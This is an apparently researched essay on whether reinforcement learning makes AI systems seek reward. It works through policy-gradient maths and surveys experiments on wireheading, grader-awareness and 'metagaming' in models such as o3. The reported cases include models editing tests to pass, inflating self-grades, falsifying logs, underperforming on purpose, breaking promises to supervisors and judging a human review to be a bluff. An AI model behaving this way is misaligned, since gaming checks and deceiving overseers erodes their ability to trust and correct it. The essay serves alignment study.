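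Fitness leaves several possibilities open, so the outcome depends on other properties, which Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". One is breadth. A single goal that applies in every situation gets strengthened in every situation, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over a kludge. Another is economy. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, that reasoning makes no difference and may disappear, leaving a system that simply wants reward. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of the effect's strength.

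Other motives closely resemble wanting reward. Policy gradient training reinforces an action according to the return that follows it, so an agent might care only about the return on its current action. If a single reward arrives at the end of each attempt, as is standard for language models, this agent behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the whole attempt. Another agent might care about remaining in use, and give up reward to stay in use.

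Developers could tell some of these motives apart with an "honest test", in which they give the system real control over its own training in a sealed environment and tell it so. If the trash robot wants presses, it should press the button as often as it can. If it wants to remain in use, it should leave the button alone, because it expects people to replace a robot that fails the test. Redwood Research worries that developers who keep retraining the systems that fail will end up with one that passes because it wants to remain in use. The test also works only if the system believes what the developers tell it.

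The behavioural selection model leaves out some influences that may be stronger than selection. A system might change its motives by reflecting on them, and systems that communicate and remember might pass motives to one another. People get many of their motives from one another in this way, through culture, so a model based only on reward would predict people's motives rather badly.

### Why the more common motive pulls ahead

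In 2026 Geodesic, a research group that studies how an AI system's starting point affects what it learns, worked through what a policy gradient does when two options earn the same reward. Each option k has a score sₖ, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(k) = e^sₖ / (sum of e^sⱼ over all options j)

Raising option k's score by a tiny amount d raises its probability by P(k) · (1 − P(k)) · d. The other options lose probability in proportion to their own probabilities, so each other option j loses P(k) · P(j) · d. Together, these changes shift the average reward V by P(k) · (Qₖ − V) · d, where Qₖ is the average reward for option k. A policy gradient moves each score in proportion to this effect, which gives the earlier formula for the average push on a strategy. If two options earn the same above-average reward, they have the same advantage over the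 average, Qₖ − V, but the score of the more common option rises more because its P(k) is larger.

Suppose the trash robot starts with a 10% chance of acting on a wish for a clean floor, a 5% chance of acting on a wish for button presses, and an 85% chance of driving around aimlessly. The button is out of reach, so both motives lead it to bin the can and earn 1, while aimless driving earns 0. The average reward is 0.15.

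- Cleaning gets a push of 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085.
- Press-seeking gets a push of 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425.
- Aimless driving gets a push of 0.85 × (−0.15) = −0.1275.

The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. Cleaning's score is growing twice as fast as press-seeking's, so the gap widens and cleaning becomes more common relative to press-seeking. This makes cleaning's score grow faster still. Applying these updates in small steps gives the following results.

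| Aimless driving | Cleaning | Press-seeking | Cleaning ÷ press-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 54% | 34% | 11% | 3 |
| 15% | 73% | 12% | 6 |
| 4% | 88% | 8% | 11 |
| 1% | 94% | 4.5% | 21 |

Press-seeking strengthens at first because both motives replace aimless driving. It then weakens, even though it always earns exactly as much as cleaning. The process slows as the average reward approaches 1, so the last step in the table takes longer than all the earlier ones together.

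In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave what they and Geodesic believe is the first proof that this ratio keeps growing. They assume continuous learning with exact averages, and at least one option that earns less than the best. They also prove that every such option eventually disappears, but they don't determine how the best options finally share the probability.

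Barzdukas and colleagues show that the difference between the e^−s values of two equally rewarded options never changes. In the robot's case, this puts a ceiling on the score of press-seeking, because its e^−s can never fall below its difference from cleaning's. The three pushes also always add up to zero, so as the score of aimless driving falls without limit, another score must rise without limit. That score must be cleaning's, since press-seeking's has a ceiling. Cleaning's share therefore approaches 100%, however small its initial lead.

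### Luck, algorithms and shared parameters

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance also matters. Geodesic simulated two equally rewarded options that started out equally common. When one happened to come up more often in the first few updates, it gained a lead that later updates tended to enlarge, so runs from the same starting point ended with different options dominant. The runs varied less when each update used more samples and a lower learning rate. Two robots with the same design and training could end up with different motives because of what they happened to do early on.

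Whether the lead grows also depends on the learning algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that a variant called the natural gradient, which rescales each update to allow for how the scores affect the probabilities, removes the first factor from the formula. The pushes on cleaning and press-seeking are then equal, so cleaning stays exactly twice as common as press-seeking, as it was at the start, and the robot ends up with a 67% chance of acting on cleaning and a 33% chance of acting on press-seeking.

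A bigger complication is that networks don't keep a separate score for each motive. Moya and colleagues allow for this in their analysis of hacks. They sort answers into hacks (H), correct answers (G) and rejected answers (N), and let d be the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the log-probability of each group fastest. If q is the share of hacks among the answers that pass, this share grows when

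(d_H − d_G) · (d_G − d_N) + q · |d_H − d_G|² > 0

The first term measures "leakage", which is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second is never negative and, for given directions, grows as hacks become more common. With a separate score for each group, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the whole expression is positive only when hacks make up more than half of the passing answers, which is the rule that the more common option grows relative to the other.

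In a network with shared parameters, the first term can be positive, and a rare hack can then become more likely relative to correct answers that earn the same reward. For example, a robot that learns to find the bin and grip its rim gets better at filling it, but might improve even more at tipping it out. The softmax result is therefore a good guide when nothing else distinguishes two motives, which may not happen often.

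### Motives that training doesn't reveal

Geodesic extended its model from actions to the motives behind them. A motive's reward is the average reward for the actions it leads to, so the same formula applies. In one simulation, an AI system has three ways of thinking. An ineffective one usually fails the task, an aligned one usually succeeds, and a misaligned one succeeds as often as the aligned one in training but behaves differently elsewhere.

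Geodesic started the system with different mixtures of the aligned and misaligned motives. The success rate in training looked the same in every run, but the system behaved well in new situations only in the run where the aligned motive started out more common. Likewise, someone watching the trash robot would see it bin more and more cans whichever motive was getting stronger. Geodesic concludes that developers should pay close attention to the motives a model has before reinforcement learning begins, but describes the simulations as a source of intuitions, not as proof that language models behave this way.

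If people learn in a similar way, early motives would have a large advantage. A child presumably seeks food and company long before it can form the idea of pursuing pleasure for its own sake. By then, other motives already control most of what the child does, so reward mostly strengthens those motives. This might explain why so few people become general reward-seekers when ordinary motives earn about as much reward.

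Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning selects among ready-made policies in real language models. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples from two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused questions labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise the same. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

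The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name the model used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% it had scored before any of this training, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. This drop happened because training had selected a character who refused the B questions, not because the model had become worse at answering them.

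In another version, the characters had no names but thought in different languages. When the model thought in English, it answered A correctly and refused B, and when it thought in Chinese, it did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers on B raised the share of Chinese thinking on B from 42% to 97%. The share on A also rose, from 40% to 95%, although thinking in Chinese led the model to refuse A. The reward depended only on the final answer, so reinforcement can select a way of thinking that the reward does not measure.

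Because Bob earned nothing on A, these experiments show only that training favours the policy that earns more. They don't test what happens when policies earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues came closer to testing this in an experiment with dates. The model learned from a mix of examples from three policies, each of which answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The cutoff was 2024 for 80% of the examples, 2025 for 15% and 2026 for 5%. The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 policies answered. The 2025 policy, which had been the more common of the two, rose to 81%.

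If the original three-to-one ratio had persisted while the first policy disappeared, the more common policy would have reached 75%. The observed figure is slightly higher, as the softmax result predicts, but the difference is too small to show that the lead grew. The experiment still suggests that a starting advantage can survive training. Because it used artificial labels and a small model, it is weaker evidence about motives that nobody deliberately installed.

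### Ties between colour and shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied motives that earn equal reward but were not set up in advance as competing policies. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step earned -0.1. When the object was always a red cross, an agent that sought red things would have earned the same reward as one that sought crosses.

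Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agents reached first. They tested every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of an agent's choices to score each object, and could then correctly predict the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. Brown and Young link this to a known tendency of the kind of image-processing network they used. The reward gave the agents no reason to prefer crosses to red things, so the network's design helped determine which they preferred.

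Earlier training also affected what the agents valued. Some agents that trained on one object and then on a second kept valuing features of the first, even when the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly, and they valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had learned to seek crosses from black crosses would learn to value red only a little from red crosses. Reversing the order of the two objects could change what the agent ended up valuing.

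This resembles blocking in rats that can already predict their sugar. When one motive already earns the reward, reinforcement does little to strengthen a new one. If the same happens with the motive to seek reward itself, an agent that reliably wants something else would be slow to acquire it. The mazes can't test this directly, because the agents saw only images and had no sign of the reward to pursue apart from the objects.

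### A rare motive that earns more

Being more common at the start protects a motive much less when the rarer motive earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can attempt a task honestly, cheat or fail. It can complete only 80% of tasks honestly, while cheating always works, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, cheating earns 1 and failing earns 0.

Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of an honest attempt, which earns a reward of 0.8, a 1% chance of a hack, which earns 1, and a 69% chance of failure, which earns 0. The average reward is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.25. The push on each behavior is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 for honest work and 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 for the hack. The score for honest work therefore grows 22 times faster at first, even though the hack earns more.

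With a step size of 1 and exact averages, the probability of honest work passes 90% after about 11 updates. The hack becomes even rarer, falling to a low of about 0.09% after some 1,600 updates. By then the model almost never fails, and its average reward is just under 0.8. Honest work now earns barely more than average, while a hack still earns 0.2 more.

The hack therefore becomes more common, very slowly at first because the model so rarely uses it. After about 6,200 updates, the model hacks more often than it works honestly. The hack's probability rises from 10% to 90% in only about 70 updates. A developer who stopped training after 5,000 updates would have an honest model and no sign in its average behaviour that further training would make it hack.

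The long delay also depends on the algorithm. With the natural gradient, the hack starts catching up with honest work from the first update, and at the same nominal step size it has caught up after about 17. The two methods' updates aren't strictly comparable, but the early advantage of honest work clearly delays the hack much less with the natural gradient.

Chance can shorten the delay as well. If each update uses eight samples, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the first eight is a hack. That update would then strengthen hacking much more than it would on average. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs learned to hack from starting points that looked safe when the researchers used exact averages. Chance could also lengthen the delay, since a hack can't be reinforced unless the model samples it.

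Heroin may be similar to the hack. If it brings more reward than ordinary life, a person's existing motives can slow the growth of the motive to take it, but won't prevent that growth in someone who keeps taking it. The outcome would be different if competing rewards were larger, as they seem to have been for most of the rats that could choose sweet water or company.

Small differences in reward can also work against harmful motives. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might occasionally fail to produce the rewarded behavior during training, and so earn slightly less than an honest one. The honest motive could then become dominant even if it was much less common at first. Early advantages can therefore help or harm, depending on which motive is common at first and which earns more, and neither is easy to measure in a real system.

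### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A motive can also gain by being useful in many places at once, as Turner accepts that thoughts about reward might be. The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. It counts a system as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In each training environment,

expected reward = p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

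Here p is the chance that the system reasons about reward on a given attempt. Reward-seeking skill is the average reward it earns when it does, and local skill is the average reward it earns when it instead relies on habits suited to the environment.

Suppose p is 1%, the reward-seeking skill is 0.6 and the local skill is 0.3. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.303, and doubling p would raise it to 0.306. The skill gap is the difference between the two skills, here 0.3, and training favours reasoning about reward as long as the gap is positive. If practice raises the local skill to 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 for any p, so training no longer favours reasoning about reward.

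The local skill and the reward-seeking skill can both improve until performance is perfect, so the system doesn't ultimately need to think about reward. The outcome depends on which skill improves first. A system gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and at the start it uses local habits 99% of the time. Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with a large skill advantage and the local skill is hard to learn. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to gain one. The essay calls the speed at which a skill improves its "learnability".

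Adding environments changes this competition, because what a system learns in one can carry over to others. Learning to sort a list does little to help a system write a sonnet, but a habit of asking what the grader wants may help with both tasks. In the simplest version of the model, all the environments are alike and each affects the others equally. Training on more of them then has the same effect as making the skills and the tendency to reason about reward easier to learn in a single environment, and whichever transfers best gains the most.

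If reward-seeking starts with a skill gap and transfers well while local skills hardly transfer, reward-seeking wins once there are enough environments. More environments are needed when the initial p is smaller. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial p multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor. The pattern also appeared in simulations where the environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the other skills.

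This is the best argument here that more training could undo the protection a common starting motive gives against reward-seeking. A system that begins with almost no tendency to think about reward might still become a reward-seeker if its training were varied enough. Developers train their most capable systems on many kinds of task, so the conditions in the model are plausible.

### Objections to the training-diversity model

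A reader of the essay objected that the model includes no penalty for reasoning or for learning a skill. Adding penalties could change the result in either direction. If one habit of reasoning about reward can replace hundreds of local skills, its total penalty may be much smaller, and it should win even from a very small start. But if reasoning about reward works only when the system already has the local skill, it adds to the total penalty. A system that can write correct code gains little from writing a paragraph about what the grader rewards, and if longer reasoning lowers reward, training should remove it.

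The model also assumes that the two skills have nothing in common, but a system that learns to program gets better at programming whether or not it is thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this assumption is probably unrealistic and suggests a version in which local learning also improves reward-seeking, but not the reverse. That version would make reward-seeking more likely. If the benefit went both ways, however, practice at reward-seeking would also improve the local skill and help close the gap.

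Other things besides reward-seeking also transfer widely. Another reader gave the example of arithmetic, which helps with many tasks and doesn't involve seeking reward. The same could be true of a motive to do what the user asked. Varied training should favour general motives over narrow ones, but it would favour reward-seeking over a general wish to be helpful only if it also contained enough tasks where being helpful earns less reward. The model doesn't address this question because it includes everything except reward-seeking under local skill.

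The model also doesn't predict what a reward-seeker will do when it has an opportunity to tamper. A system that tries to produce what a good grader would like to see might behave perfectly well, while one that looks for ways to change the recorded score might not. The model counts both as reward-seekers because it sorts each attempt into only two kinds.

Researchers have seen trained systems reason about reward, but nobody has tested whether the theoretical model explains why. *Physics of RL* proposes a first test. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that it sometimes reasons about reward, and choose tasks where this reasoning gives it a measurable advantage. They would train copies on one task at a time to measure how fast each skill improves and how well it transfers, then train other copies on larger and larger sets of tasks. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be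 able to start out rarer and still take over as the number of tasks grows.

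## What trained AI systems show

Trained AI systems often cheat on tests, but their cheating seldom shows why they did it. Suppose a coding model has to write a function that adds two numbers, and a faulty test requires 2 + 2 to give 5. The model adds a line that returns 5 for that input, and its code passes. It may have expected the passing test to bring reward, or wanted to look successful to the user. It may also just have a habit of making failing tests pass, because training repeatedly reinforced it.

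These motives lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. If the model learned that the test no longer affected its reward, a reward-seeker would have no reason to keep the extra line. A model that wanted to impress the user would keep it as long as the user looked at the test results, and a model acting out of habit would keep it whether or not the user looked.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Turner thinks this reasoning doesn't settle whether a model seeks reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying the way AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value it for its own sake. Turner's 2022 essay argued against only the last of these possibilities.

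Models can also aim at a grader, the process that scores their outputs, without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in situations designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took final actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The paper also cites an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

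### Systems that can set their own reward

In 2024 Anthropic researchers published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early test of whether a language model would tamper with its reward. They trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it hadn't trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

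Turner counts this as support for his view, because the model could edit its obviously flawed reward function and almost never did. But the model had never earned reward by editing that code. The experiment measured how far a tendency to game tasks spreads to an option the model hasn't tried. People who have never tried heroin also feel little craving for it. Later experiments let systems learn from the tampering itself.

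Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple sums and summarise news articles. Training ran for 500 rounds, using REINFORCE with a baseline. After each answer, the model graded its own work between 0 and 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward depended on the true quality of the answer.

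When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, that reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, quality was about 0.20. That is also low, but the measure counts word overlap with a reference summary, so even a decent summary can score badly. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades didn't affect the reward, and by 0.92 when they did, so letting the grades set the reward accounted for roughly 0.37 of the inflation.

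This is wireheading, but it doesn't require a desire for reward, because a policy gradient can reinforce the grade like any other output. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on sums while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models might treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward. But only the grade earned reward in this condition, so the accuracy was more likely an existing ability that training hadn't degraded.

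### When tampering is a failure to learn

Africa and Ting prove that always giving the top grade is the best strategy if honest work can't earn the maximum. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case where the best strategy includes doing the task. His agents moved through small grid worlds, and in one of them they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To guide them, he gave them three artificial needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total drive D is the sum of their squares, and each step pays a reward equal to the fall in D:

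reward at step t = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

The sum of these rewards over an episode equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent can get a total reward of at most 0.75 from meeting its needs. Reaching the goal gives a separate reward, which is about 0.98 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives an immediate reward of 0.75, but an agent that stops there misses the larger reward for reaching the goal. He checked 200 layouts of each world and found that the best plans he considered used the reset once or twice and still solved the task.

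The trained agents didn't find these plans. When they could reset their needs, 2 of 80 learned to solve the key-and-door task, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. In another world, none of the 20 agents with the reset learned to solve the task, while all 20 without it did. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents with no needs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 that could reset their needs.

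The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they didn't learn to press the reset button constantly either. One likely reason is that an agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the reset about every seventh step, so its needs never build up. Picking up the key then relieves almost nothing, and the rewards meant to guide the agent towards the goal mostly disappear. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to make every agent learn the task again, but a penalty of 0.01 helped only 3 of 20.

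A better learner would have done less damage here, because it would have pressed the reset briefly and then gone to the goal. In Africa and Ting's set-up, however, it would have given itself the maximum reward every time. The claim that better learning leads to wireheading therefore depends on whether the task still provides reward after the agent has tampered. But these agents were tiny and could not represent reward as a concept.

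### More reasoning about graders

Large language models have a concept of reward, and some use it more as training goes on. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* described a stage of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is OpenAI's term for reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the task's scenario.

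Metagaming increased on tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% early on to 20.6% later, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change.

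The model's reasoning also responded to incentives. In one test, OpenAI told the model it was being evaluated and that scoring too high would stop its release. Its remarks about being evaluated increased over training. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that scoring too low would stop the release, the remarks didn't increase.

More reasoning about reward did not clearly lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, its rate of lying fluctuated but ended close to where it started. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which training on reward hacking led to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. OpenAI ran some of that study's tests on its own model and found no such misbehaviour.

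Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where high scores block release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model almost stopped falsifying logs, but OpenAI doesn't know whether it did so for good reasons or just no longer writes its reasoning down.

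*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay disputed at length in 2026, objects to the whole concept. It argues that any capable language model has to work out where its input came from, and that if the input probably comes from a test, thinking about the test is accurate. This is a fair objection to treating the reasoning as a fault, but it is a less convincing explanation of the increase, because the increase depended on what the model stood to gain.

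### Good answers reached through bad reasoning

OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in this part of o3's training, so it is not obvious why reasoning about graders became more common. An experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggests one possible route. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. They instructed it in the system prompt to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time.

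The researchers used a prompt that encouraged cheating to generate ten answers per problem. They kept only answers that didn't cheat, checking them with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples with the prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training, even though every answer it had learned from was honest. When they left the prompt in the training examples, cheating went down.

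The honest answers still reflected the instruction. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the reasoning for these answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one case, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests but then wrote the correct function. Training without the prompt taught the model to bring up such ideas unasked.

Turner, who mentored the project, takes this as support for his older claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A reader distinguished this from the claim that training on a line of reasoning makes it more likely, which is clearly true because the written reasoning is part of the text the model learns to produce. The experiment supports that claim much more directly than Turner's, which concerns the unwritten computation inside the network. Training might find a different computation that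 produces the same words. The researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning on selected examples instead of a policy gradient, and they did not try training on the answers alone.

The effect also depended on how much the model cheated before training. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. For a model that often cheats, the honest answers in the examples apparently matter more than the suspicious reasoning. Even so, every model cheated more after this training than after training that kept the encouraging prompt.

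If the same thing happens in reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct answer could strengthen any thoughts about the grader that came before it. Developers could then increase reasoning about reward without ever rewarding a cheat, though nobody has shown that this happened to o3.

### A number the user didn't ask for

None of this shows that a model will choose reward over its instructions. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) sets up that choice about as simply as possible. For example, the user asks for an even number, but a grading note in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns the reward, so the model can't satisfy both.

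During o3's training for ability, the model followed the hint more and more often. The same happened when the note used a word such as "score" or "grade", but not when it used an unattractive one such as "cost" or "loss". This makes it less likely that the model was simply following any hint that stood out. Late in training, it even decoded and followed a hint written in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable.

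The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. It also sometimes did so when the prompt said that a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the review was a bluff. The version of o3 that OpenAI released followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

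This comes close to Turner's behavioural test from 2022, in which a reward optimizer would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. But the model had only one line of text as evidence, and it may have taken the hint to be what the user really wanted. Its reasoning alternated between many interpretations, including that the developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning".

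One commenter thought the results pointed to a model that wants reward in the current episode, because a model with long-term plans would be foolish to expose itself in such an easy test. Someone replied that exposure probably did the model no harm at this stage, since no one had yet trained it to appear well behaved, and developers were unlikely to retrain it heavily over a toy problem. A model with long-term aims might therefore have learned a general habit of seeking reward, because that had worked throughout its training. They concluded that nobody can tell which kind of model this was, and that seems right.

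### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another weakness of telling a model what the grader wants is that the model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI report that GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. So they changed the model's beliefs through training instead.

They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style while another party prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention either preference. For a style f, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

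gap = R(grader wants f, developer doesn't) − R(developer wants f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed the conflict because an earlier version, with documents about one party only, had failed. If a model reads only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it may infer that users like them too and use them to please the users.

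To check the method, researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three harder sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the same stage of training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader disagreed with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the disagreement was between two parties other than the grader, the model's tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little. The growing tendency to side with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks,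 but results on the other two were mixed.

Quotation marks don't matter much, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish the task only with that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: believes grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

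In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task than when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty (0.87/0.13 against 0.09/0.91). The early checkpoint's odds were about twice as high. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9% when it believed that honesty earned reward, even though it also believed that the company's leaders preferred it to finish the task.

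This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more of a reward-seeker, as the training-diversity model predicts. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have depended on beliefs about the grader. But the evidence comes from one training run, before safety training, and mostly from short tasks. The method can't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

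### Habits and flexible pursuit

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that outside researchers had trained on coding tasks. Both models had learned to pass by editing the test files. If they had learned only that narrow habit, the training shouldn't have changed how much a grader's preferences about code influenced them.

Learning to cheat had a large effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers measured how often the model built lists in a compact form or with a loop. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points before the model learned to cheat and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The outside researchers had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to learn reward-seeking faster. So learning one kind of cheating can make a model favour the grader more in general, but the size of the effect varies a lot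 between models.

Everyday experience with AI systems suggests that habits matter too. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, a model may keep exaggerating its success after a user has made clear that this is annoying, even when it agrees that the user dislikes it. If the model were trying to satisfy the user, or even a careless judge standing in for the user, it should adapt. Its behavior looks more like that of the trash robot that keeps bumping into its button.

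One of the researchers behind the work on o3 replied that models plainly do adapt to what they think the grader will reward. The essay had already accepted this for some situations and denied only that it explains most of what users see, so the two sides were closer than the exchange made them sound. Another participant suggested that the difference may lie in how easily a model can guess what earns reward. Guessing works well when the grader is a simple test, but when code is graded on many criteria in a realistic setting, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

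A model can therefore seek reward in tasks that resemble its training and behave differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues accept this and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given set of situations. Similarly, someone who plays slot machines compulsively may pay no attention to rewards at work.

### Turner's defence and his prediction

In 2025 people often asked Turner whether widespread reward hacking had proved him wrong. He answered that the hacking was almost entirely specification gaming, which does not tamper with the reward mechanism. His essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself, and he still thinks training won't produce those on its own.

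Turner did give up one of his 2022 arguments, that a system early in training wouldn't know about reward, so reinforcement couldn't make reward its main goal. The argument may hold for children, but language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start and be reinforced. He also worries that models have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and may behave that way. Partly for these reasons, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

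He still made a prediction that could prove him wrong. It would fail if a published result showed a system that meets three conditions:

- When it has to choose between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- This behaviour comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach the system to maximise reward.
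- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is about whether such a result would still appear in a model that had never read about AI, or whether researchers could show in some other way that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype of AI.

The experiments on o3 don't meet the third condition, because a model that writes an odd number to please a grader hasn't interfered with the grader. But this condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only a reliable preference for reward over the task. In 2025 he acknowledged that reward optimization includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximise reward, and said there were no experimental data on that kind. The toy environment and the work on beliefs about graders have since provided some.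 These data don't refute his prediction, but they weaken his broader claim that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward, at least for models that haven't yet had safety training.

Some of Turner's critics think the absence of wireheading is weak evidence that models don't seek reward, because models may lack a reliable way to wirehead. One argued that many people might well wirehead if they had a reliable way to do it, and that most people avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way of getting reward over a lifetime. Another participant added that drugs make people less capable, whereas pursuing reward might make an AI system more capable, so an AI system would have less reason to avoid it.

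A sceptic in the same discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of opportunity, arguing that reinforcement can't give models the goal of overwriting their reward if they hardly ever get the chance to do it during training. He also doubted that the question matters much in practice, since a model in use usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Others pointed out that this would change if companies kept training models while people used them.

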